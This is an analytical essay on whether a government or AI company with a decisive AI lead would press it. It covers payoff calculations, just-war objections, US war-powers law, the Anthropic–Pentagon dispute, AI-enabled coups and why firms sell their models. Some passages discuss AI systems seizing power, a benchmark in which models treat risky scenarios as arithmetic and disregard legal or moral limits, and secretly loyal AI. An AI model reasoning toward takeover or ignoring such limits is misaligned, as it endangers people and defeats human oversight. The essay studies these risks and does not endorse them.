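| How value rises with resources | Chance needed with 10% | Chance needed with 30% | Chance needed with 60% | Net gain from certain success, starting with 30% |
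|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| As the square root | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| As the fourth root | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

A state requires a higher chance of success before attacking if it expects to grow by waiting, and a lower one if it expects to decline. For example, a state whose utility is the fourth root of its share, and which expects that share to fall from 30% to 10% if it waits, would attack at a 56% chance of success instead of 74%.

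When success is certain, every state in the table attacks, because 1 is greater than any *V* below 1. Diminishing value still makes the gain from attacking smaller. If attacking also reduced the payoff by 0.3, the fourth-root state would hold back but the other two would not. Without any such reduction, the only states that hold back are those that see no value in having more and those that object to the act itself.

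Even a state that wants nothing more may attack to protect what it has. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the reasoning with an example about paying an AI system not to rebel. Extra money soon adds so little value for the system that it prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Either prize would satisfy it almost completely, so it picks the more probable one. A contented state would reason about its security in the same way. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping what it has under peace and a 95% chance if it disarms its rivals, it attacks.

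This matters because people who want to win the AI race usually say their aim is security. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that advocates of an American race to superintelligence justify it as protection against a rival that might get there first, not as a means of expansion.

*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. That is plausible, but hardly anyone has had a realistic chance of succeeding, so we cannot infer from history how many would have tried if they had such a chance. The paper accepts that risk aversion would not restrain an AI system that was nearly certain of winning.

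### AI systems as decision-makers and advisers

Bostrom thought an AI system with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. Its goals might never be fully satisfied, and it might not share human caution or scruples. It might also see the consequences more clearly, and a single system would have no fellow conspirators to fear. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the chapter, one reader suggested that the United States, during its atomic monopoly, would probably have declined even odds of world hegemony or destruction, but that an AI system that cared about the resources of the whole reachable universe might have accepted. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments assume takeover would be very easy. If it is not, an AI system also has to weigh the chance of failure.

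Researchers can now test part of Bostrom's claim. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 was cautious and valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the researchers count as fully risk-neutral. Many of the newest models also treated realistic scenarios as plain arithmetic and gave surprisingly little weight to legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer very often, so the trend is not an inevitable result of making models more capable.

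These were mostly hypothetical bets at even odds, and the researchers warn that the answers may not predict what a model does when it acts for itself. But the answers are relevant to the advice a model might give. A risk-neutral adviser would tell the state in the example to attack at a 31% chance of success, even though a 69% chance of failure would horrify most human officials.

Training an AI system to be cautious would not necessarily restrain a government that uses it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes statements that developers could use to shape a model's character, including "I am content with enough". Under these statements, the model is cautious with its own resources but follows the user's preferences when it handles the user's. A model trained this way might never seek power for itself but still help an ambitious government take risks to gain power.

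### Moral objections to pressing a lead

The traditional objection to preventive war is that it attacks people who have done nothing wrong yet. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first only if its enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A rival's growing strength is not enough. Jeff McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) that most of the soldiers who would die have not helped plan any aggression and may never have agreed to take part in any, so it is hard to see what makes them legitimate targets.

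By these standards, a leader could not attack a country merely because that country was six months from building superintelligence. An attack might be justified if the rival had announced plans to use the system for conquest. Someone who thinks the new system would be unstoppable could reply that waiting for clear evidence of hostile intent means waiting until defence is impossible. Walzer's third condition would then be easy to meet, but the other two would still have to be met.

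An attack that killed nobody would escape McMahan's objection. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could safely disarm all the others at the press of a button, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells the example for business readers. Moral objections would then have to be about how the leader treated people in the disarmed countries, who would be living under a power they had not chosen.

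John Locke argued in 1689 that an unjust conqueror gains no right to be obeyed, and that promises extracted by force do not count as consent. John Stuart Mill added the practical worry in 1859 that a people that has not won its own freedom is unlikely to keep it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) makes the most demanding version of the argument, which is that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could become cruel whenever he liked. On this view, a leader that disarmed the world and then governed it generously would still be wronging everyone.

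On Pettit's view, being able to interfere with others at will makes someone their master, so a leader that could dominate other countries would already be their master even if it chose not to interfere. Holding back would be better than pressing its advantage, but other countries would have a legitimate complaint until the leader gave up some of its power.

### The case for benevolent dominance

A leader could accept all this and still conclude that it had a duty to press its advantage, because somebody worse might take over if it held back. Suppose it values a world of several independent powers at 1, its own rule at 0.6 and a rival's rule at 0. If pressing is sure to succeed, it is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 1 − *r*, where *r* is the chance that the rival later takes over. The leader should press if *r* exceeds 0.4.

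The argument is valid, but it depends on the leader's own estimates of how good its rule would be and how likely a rival is to take over. If the leader slightly overrates its own rule, at 0.9, a 10% chance of a rival's takeover is enough to justify pressing its advantage. Few governments would rate their own rule poorly, and in a race most have reason to think badly of their competitors.

Another argument is that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could end the arms race by stopping anyone else from building dangerous systems. Bertrand Russell's case for an atomic ultimatum had the same form. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the pursuit of such an advantage the "dominance doctrine", and points out that forcibly stopping every other AI programme would make the first state's position permanent. Even a leader who sincerely wanted only to prevent a catastrophe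 would have to watch every other country's computers indefinitely, so the aim is much less limited than it sounds.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a milder proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, use it to gain "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman), and share the benefits with countries that supported it. The coalition's opponents would eventually find it better to join than to compete. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' strong position at the end of the Cold War.

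Much of Amodei's plan relies on outgrowing rivals, and he did not propose conquering anyone. But the last stage comes close to coercion, since a government that gives up competing because it cannot fight a superior enemy is yielding to an implied threat. The plan's main advantage over disarming everyone by force is that most countries could choose whether to join.

Katzke and Futerman think a race for such an advantage would defeat its own purpose. China and Russia might fight to prevent it. If the democracies won anyway, whoever controlled the superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home, which the authors think would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances. This objection is strong against a plan whose moral appeal depends on the winners being democracies. It is weaker against a coalition that keeps a modest lead and divides control among several governments,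 though such a coalition would find it harder to stay ahead.

Bostrom considers a dominant state that acts for everyone's benefit and replaces national rivalries with a fair, representative world government. If it did so without bloodshed, he is not sure there would be a sound moral objection. But he includes a version in which the leader wins the world over with extremely effective propaganda. If people persuaded that way said they consented, that would prove very little.

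### What leaders say they want

The American government has made AI dominance official policy. A January 2025 executive order committed the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to speed up their adoption of AI in pursuit of military dominance.

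Dominance in these documents mostly means having the best technology, the strongest forces and the largest share of the market. The Action Plan promotes sales of American systems to allies and contains no plan to disarm China. But it doesn't specify how much superiority would be enough, as one would expect a government with limited aims to do.

Chinese leaders use gentler language. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A government that is behind has an obvious interest in saying this, as the Soviet Union did when it condemned nuclear weapons.

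The heads of AI companies have expressed more concern about concentrated power. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated with any person, company or country. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still wanted democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, but would rule out uses that made them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also named AI companies among those that might misuse powerful AI.

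Public statements are poor evidence of what anyone would do with a decisive lead. Ambitious leaders have strong reason to sound modest until their lead is secure, and some with limited aims may talk of dominance to win votes or funding.

### Whether power changes people's aims

Even a sincere leader might change once it had overwhelming power. Psychologists have tried to test this in the laboratory, with disappointing results. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone and others to remember someone having power over them. Each person then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had remembered having power were more likely to draw it so that it was readable from their own point of view. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things as others do.

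Many Labs 3 repeated the study in 2016 and found no evidence of the effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, got mixed results. Their combined odds ratio was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

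Lammers and colleagues defend the method by arguing that remembering power affects confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour mainly in people who find the memory easy to recall, so a study can fail if its participants find it hard. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) disputes the premise, arguing that journals' preference for positive results can explain all the evidence that ease of recall matters. Khademi's *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (2020) raises a different concern, that participants may guess what the experimenter expects and behave accordingly.

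People's goals may matter more than how much power they have. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information to themselves. In the first experiment, when participants focused on the task, those with high power shared 0.8 important items, compared with 1.7 for those with low power. The gap was smaller in the other two experiments. When participants had a goal for the group, those with high power shared about as much as everyone else.

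None of this comes close to governing a superpower. Studies of real leaders are more relevant but harder to interpret. David Owen, a former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson examined a century of American presidents and British prime ministers in *Hubris Syndrome* (2009). They concluded that several, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush, had become reckless and contemptuous of advice while in office. But they made these diagnoses from the public record, knowing how each leader's career had turned out. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied more than 2,000 heads of government more systematically. They found that experiences before taking office, such as fighting as a rebel, help to predict which leaders start conflicts. If so, a new leader may change a country's aims more than the effects of power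 on an existing leader would.

Patell and Guest call the general difficulty the "type shift problem". A state's willingness to dominate its rivals can change because new people take office or because the same people want more as dominance comes within reach. Officials have never experienced anything like a decisive lead, so neither they nor their rivals can confidently predict how they would react to one. An American lead lasting more than four years would also span at least one presidential election, so other countries would have to judge the intentions of a president not yet elected.

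## Domestic checks on a government that leads in AI

A president who wants to attack still needs other people to approve, fund and carry out the attack. Anyone among them who can refuse is a domestic check. These checks don't change the losses and gains in the payoff condition, but they increase the number of people who must think the attack is worth the risk.

### Who can refuse

In the United States, Congress can withhold money or order troops home. Courts can declare an act unlawful, but judges usually avoid ruling on whether a war is legal. They dismissed suits by members of Congress over Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011. Officials can object, leak or resign. Military officers must refuse a clearly illegal order but must obey a lawful one even if they think it is foolish. Voters can punish the president's party at the next election, and companies can decline to sell the government what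 it needs.

A president can replace some of the people who act as checks on the government. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Judges and members of Congress are much harder to remove, but they act more slowly.

### War powers and covert action

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities. The president must end the operation if Congress does not authorise it within 60 days, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* notes that several administrations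 have nonetheless conducted military operations without explicit approval.

They could do so partly because the Resolution does not define "hostilities". American aircraft and drones were still striking Libya when the 60 days ran out in May 2011. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that these were not hostilities under the law, because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate and the United States was using modest force. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration reportedly told members of Congress that its strikes on suspected drug boats were not hostilities either, because the crews could not endanger American forces.

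By that reasoning, the law constrains an attacker less as the risk to its own forces falls, and a state whose victims could not hit back would have the best argument that it was not engaged in hostilities.

A fast operation can also be over before Congress acts. After American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, the Senate voted 52–47 to advance a resolution against further military action there. Six days later it voted 51–50 to drop it, after Republican leaders argued that no American forces were then fighting in Venezuela.

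A separate law governs covert action, operations to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress beforehand. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a report "in a timely fashion", which it does not define. President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986, and Congress learned of them from the press that November. None of these rules lets Congress veto an operation.

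The law on covert action also exempts "traditional military activities", and in 2018 Congress put clandestine military cyber operations in that category.

Suppose that American military hackers in Maryland disable a rival's air defences and nuclear command system in one afternoon.

| Legal check | How the attack could pass it |
|---|---|
| Report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities | The hackers never leave Maryland and nobody is shooting at them |
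| End of the operation after 60 days | The attack is over on the first day |
| Finding and advance notice for covert action | Clandestine military cyber operations are exempt |
| Written notice to the armed services committees of a sensitive military cyber operation | The notice is due up to 48 hours after the operation |
| Congress's control of spending | Congress has already paid for the computers and the staff |

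Government lawyers might still object. The Justice Department accepts that a large enough operation is a war in the constitutional sense and needs Congress's approval. Its test is the operation's expected nature, scope and duration, including the risk of escalation. An attack on a nuclear power's deterrent ought to be the clearest example of such a war. But if the leader's AI systems forecast that the rival could not respond, the government could expect a short operation with little escalation, and its lawyers would have much weaker grounds to object.

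### Whether democracies start fewer preventive wars

Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argued that only non-democratic states fight preventive wars against rising rivals. He claimed that declining democracies come to terms with a rising democracy and form defensive alliances against a rising autocracy. An obvious reason is that the public bears the burden of a war and will not readily accept it to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

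Jack Levy replied in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008) that democracies have fought preventive wars. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because a large purchase of Soviet-bloc arms would soon strengthen it, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with majority public support. A defender of Schweller could answer that Egypt and Iraq were not rising great powers, but counting only rising great powers leaves very few cases. Britain accommodated the United States and found allies against Germany before 1914, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but both countries had reasons that were at least partly military.

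Experiments can test the public's role more directly. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked about 760 British adults and roughly 1,000 Americans whether their country should attack the nuclear sites of a state that would soon have its first bomb. They varied whether that state was a democracy. Among the British, 34% supported attacking an autocracy and 21% a democracy. Among the Americans, the figures were 53% and 42%. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and had more moral qualms about attacking it.

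The effect is substantial, but it protects democracies, and China is an autocracy. Just over half of the Americans surveyed supported a preventive strike on an autocracy. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed in 2018 that respondents who read that a country is democratic also make other assumptions about it, such as about its religion and ethnic make-up, so regime type may not account for the whole gap in support.

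Leaders seem to respond to public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo later ran experiments on current and former members of Israel's parliament, who were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found in *While Dangers Gather* (2007) that American presidents used major force less often when their party held fewer seats in Congress, but that the frequency of small operations hardly changed. A president might see a cyberattack as a small operation, however much damage it did.

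### Congress and the strikes on Iran

The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 ended before Congress voted on them. President Trump reported them to Congress within 48 hours, citing his authority as commander in chief. Three days after the ceasefire began, a resolution to require congressional approval for further attacks failed in the Senate, 47–53.

Congress had much more time to act on the war that began on 28 February 2026. The 60 days ran out around 1 May without a vote to authorise the fighting. On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 to approve a House resolution directing Trump to end hostilities. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that this was the first time both chambers had directed a president to do so under the 1973 law.

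The war went on. The two chambers had passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to obey one, but CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* explains that administrations of both parties have called this procedure unconstitutional, and the White House did so again in June. They have a serious argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot bind the executive without presenting a measure to the president. A joint resolution avoids the problem, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 with one on the war in Yemen (DeCamp, 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so in practice a president needs the support of only 34 senators to continue a war, unless Congress cuts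 off the money.

Trump attacked the Republicans who had voted against him, and some changed their votes on another measure soon afterwards. In July the House passed a second resolution while the Senate rejected a similar one, according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). On 24 September the Senate rejected another by 49–50. This was the Senate's fourteenth war powers vote since the fighting began, according to Israel National News' *Senate narrowly rejects measure to block Iran military action without Congress*.

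By then most Americans thought the war had harmed the country's interests and was not worth it. Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections on 3 November, and voters named the war among their main concerns. Sixteen days later the outgoing Senate still rejected a resolution, by 48–51. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier one, told CBS News that a measure that does not go to the president is "just a statement from Congress". He preferred to use the funding process to hold Hegseth accountable.

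These votes may have had unseen effects, such as deterring Trump from sending ground troops for fear of losing more senators. But neither Congress nor the voters had stopped the war in nearly nine months, though it was unpopular and costly. They would have had much less chance of stopping an operation that took an afternoon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also tried to limit how the American military used AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those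 two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage by adversaries in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

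Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want judges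 managing how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not stop other federal agencies from buying it.

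Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

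The government has a reasonable argument about who should decide, since Anthropic is unelected and a company able to stop an unjust attack could also obstruct a justified defence. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that operations depend on.

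More fundamentally, the refusal was a weak check on pressing a lead because Anthropic's military terms already permitted offensive cyber operations. Neither of its two remaining restrictions would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to plan an attack on a rival's networks. Anthropic also had only a contract to rely on, since it could not see how the military used the model or switch it off. American forces reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

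A government with several suppliers needs only one to agree. If each of four companies independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

A firm whose model had no equal would be in a stronger position. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with unusual cyber abilities. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. But the government would also have more reason to force such a firm to cooperate. It might try to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, though nobody has tested in court whether that law can compel a company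 to remove a model's restrictions.

### Checks in China

China's constitution gives the national legislature the power to decide on war, but the Communist Party controls the legislature. The Party's leader, Xi Jinping, also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission had seven members in October 2022. By the end of January 2026, the Party had expelled or begun investigating five of them, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, leaving Xi and one other member.

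In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks found that autocracies in which other powerful figures can punish the leader start about as few conflicts as democracies, while regimes built around one person start more. Xi's purges of generals suggest that China is moving towards one-person rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether he removed them for corruption, for disloyalty, or because they resisted his plans and so acted as a check on him.

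Public opinion sometimes matters in China too. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, although the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed about 1,800 Chinese adults online and found that about 55% would support a full-scale war to take Taiwan and about a third would oppose it. Respondents may have hidden their views because the government punishes dissent.

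No Chinese AI company has publicly refused the army's terms. Perhaps none has wanted to, or none could do so safely, since a 2017 law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. Western researchers can read the court record of Anthropic's dispute but have no comparable source for China, so they may be unable to tell whether Chinese companies are resisting quietly.

### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

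Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader whose machines can do the work of soldiers and officials no longer needs many people to cooperate.

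They describe several routes. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to them, and the army might later adopt those systems. A small group might have exclusive access to models much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. Katzke and Futerman fear, for similar reasons, that superintelligence would destroy democratic checks.

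The fewer people an operation needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose an operation needs 1,000 people, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose or stop it. The operation would then go ahead about once in 23,000 attempts. If AI reduced the number of people needed to 100, it would go ahead 37% of the time, and with ten people, 90% of the time. Real organisations can replace someone who refuses, and people often follow their colleagues, so the true effect of needing fewer people would be smaller.

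Davidson and his colleagues are concerned with seizures of power at home. Soldiers obey orders to attack foreigners more readily than orders to shoot fellow citizens, so an attack abroad probably meets less resistance to begin with. AI would therefore remove less of a check on foreign attacks than on domestic seizures of power.

One reply is that governments will replace people with AI slowly and visibly. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, using AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). People still worked alongside these systems, and Congress could require that they continue to. But the article also predicts that armed forces will use AI agents in offensive cyber operations over the next few years. These operations need no robots or infantry, so they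 may be the first in which a government can do without people.

AI systems might also refuse orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers train AI agents to disobey illegal ones. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so a refusal could halt an entire operation at once, whereas a human refusal removes only one person. But a government that obtained a version without this training would face no dissent from any of the copies. A law-following system would also carry out any attack that American law allows, which might include the one from Maryland.

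Davidson and his colleagues want governments to prohibit military systems that are loyal to one person, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best models. Shared access could strengthen existing checks. For example, a congressional committee with its own capable AI could review records of military operations much faster than its staff do now, if the executive handed them over.

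### A quick and bloodless success

The war in Iran was unpopular from the start, and it brought high prices and American deaths, which a quick and bloodless victory would avoid. About 80% of Americans approved of the 1989 invasion of Panama, which removed the country's ruler within two weeks with 23 American deaths. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found in *Success Matters* (2006) that Americans tolerate casualties fairly well if they expect to win.

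Voters might not hold a president to a public pledge never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, either. The president could expect to lose support for breaking it, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

Voters would not necessarily approve of their government using an AI lead to dominate other countries. The seizure of Venezuela's president was fast and no Americans died, yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just afterward, only about a third of Americans approved, about a third disapproved, and the rest were unsure. Some voters would probably object to dominating other countries on principle, or worry that a president who had just disarmed the world would be hard to control at home. But they would be objecting after the fact, and a later government might be reluctant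 to give up the advantage.

Domestic critics could object to an attack on a rival only if they knew about it. If the attack looked like a series of accidents in the rival's networks, and the president had told only a few members of Congress, there might be no public debate until the government chose to take credit.

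## Why AI firms sell their technology rather than keep it

A company that leads in AI earns money by letting other people use its models, but this gives away some of its advantage through diffusion, the spread of AI capability to customers, allies and competitors. In the payoff condition, revenue from peaceful sales raises *V*, the value of not pressing, while diffusion lowers *p* by narrowing the lead. If commercial pressure always forced companies to sell, they could hardly build a decisive lead in private.

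Selling access to a model spreads its use further than the knowledge of how to build it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on servers they control and charge for the answers, so customers never receive the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Rivals can still train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation, or use the models to speed up their own research.

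### The case for diffusion

AI firms need revenue to pay for computing power, which is expensive. Tom's Hardware, using figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter earnings, put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. The two companies' combined run rate was less than a fifth of what the other four planned to spend, though those four companies' data centres also serve many other customers.

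Investors can cover the lost revenue for a while. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project could live for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government, and noted that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. Firms now need far more money, but they can also raise far more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale on 19 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company. That would replace all its revenue for 15 months at a run rate of $65 billion a year. Google and Meta could draw on their advertising profits for longer.

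A stronger reason to sell is that rivals are close behind. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months falls in that range. If a model will be the best available for only four months, a firm that withholds it for that long gives up the whole period in which it could charge the most. But rivals stay close partly because they learn from what the leader publishes and sells, so they might fall further behind if it stopped.

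Many thousands of customers using a model for legal or medical work will also notice failures that its developers miss, and the firm can train on records of their use where contracts allow. This is a weaker reason to sell a model built for AI research, because the firm's own engineers are already expert users. Companies publish little about how much customer data improves their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much a firm would lose by not selling.

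Shareholders also want sales. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes an outright race for market share and investors' cash. He notes that before its share sale Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. According to Freedom Bunker, its prospectus described a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Yet investors took one delay calmly. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed work on its next model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. This is weak evidence that investors tolerate delays, because it covers only one morning's trading and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

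Finally, governments promote exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support sales abroad of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. But the government also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has turned away companies under Chinese state control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). CSIS expects further tension because the companies want global markets while Washington wants self-sufficiency. Under these restrictions, exports spread AI to friendly countries but not to the rivals an American government would be most likely to coerce.

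### When a model is worth more inside the firm

A firm has less reason to sell a model if the model's most valuable use is helping to build its successor. Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so other researchers cannot check the estimate.

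Kokotajlo used a toy model to show how keeping innovations secret could help a leading project stay ahead. Each project can use every public innovation plus its own private ones. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leading project makes 12 and the runner-up makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. After three years the leader can use 336 innovations and the runner-up 330. The leader stays ahead even though it produces far less than everyone else combined. Its lead over the runner-up grows from two innovations after the first year to six after the third, and would grow faster if having more innovations also helped a project invent faster. He imagined that the leading companies would at some point "go quiet", with huge investments or government money behind them.

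The toy model leaves out that a firm can spend its sales income on more computers and other firms' technology, while a firm that keeps its technology to itself has only its backers' money. If AI makes the economy grow very quickly, people who fund a secretive project for three years may end up much poorer than those who backed a seller. A government does not have this problem, because its tax revenue grows with the economy.

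A firm also gains less than it might seem by keeping a model to itself, because it can sell the model and use it for research at the same time. Stopping sales would only free the computing power that customers were using, keep the model from rivals and conceal what it can do.

A firm could also use its best model to make products that compete with its customers' products. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, for security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that took over one industry after another like this would outgrow its competitors without coercing anybody, but it would have much less need to sell them its model.

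### Four months without sales

Suppose a firm with a run rate of $65 billion stops all sales for four months and puts its computers to work on research. At a steady run rate it loses at most

$$\$65\text{ billion} \times \frac{4}{12} \approx \$22\text{ billion}$$

in revenue over that period. The actual loss would be smaller if it went on selling older models, and it would save the cost of serving customers. If that cost were 40% of revenue, the net loss would be about $13 billion. Some customers might never come back, however. If they accounted for a tenth of revenue, the firm would lose another $6.5 billion a year.

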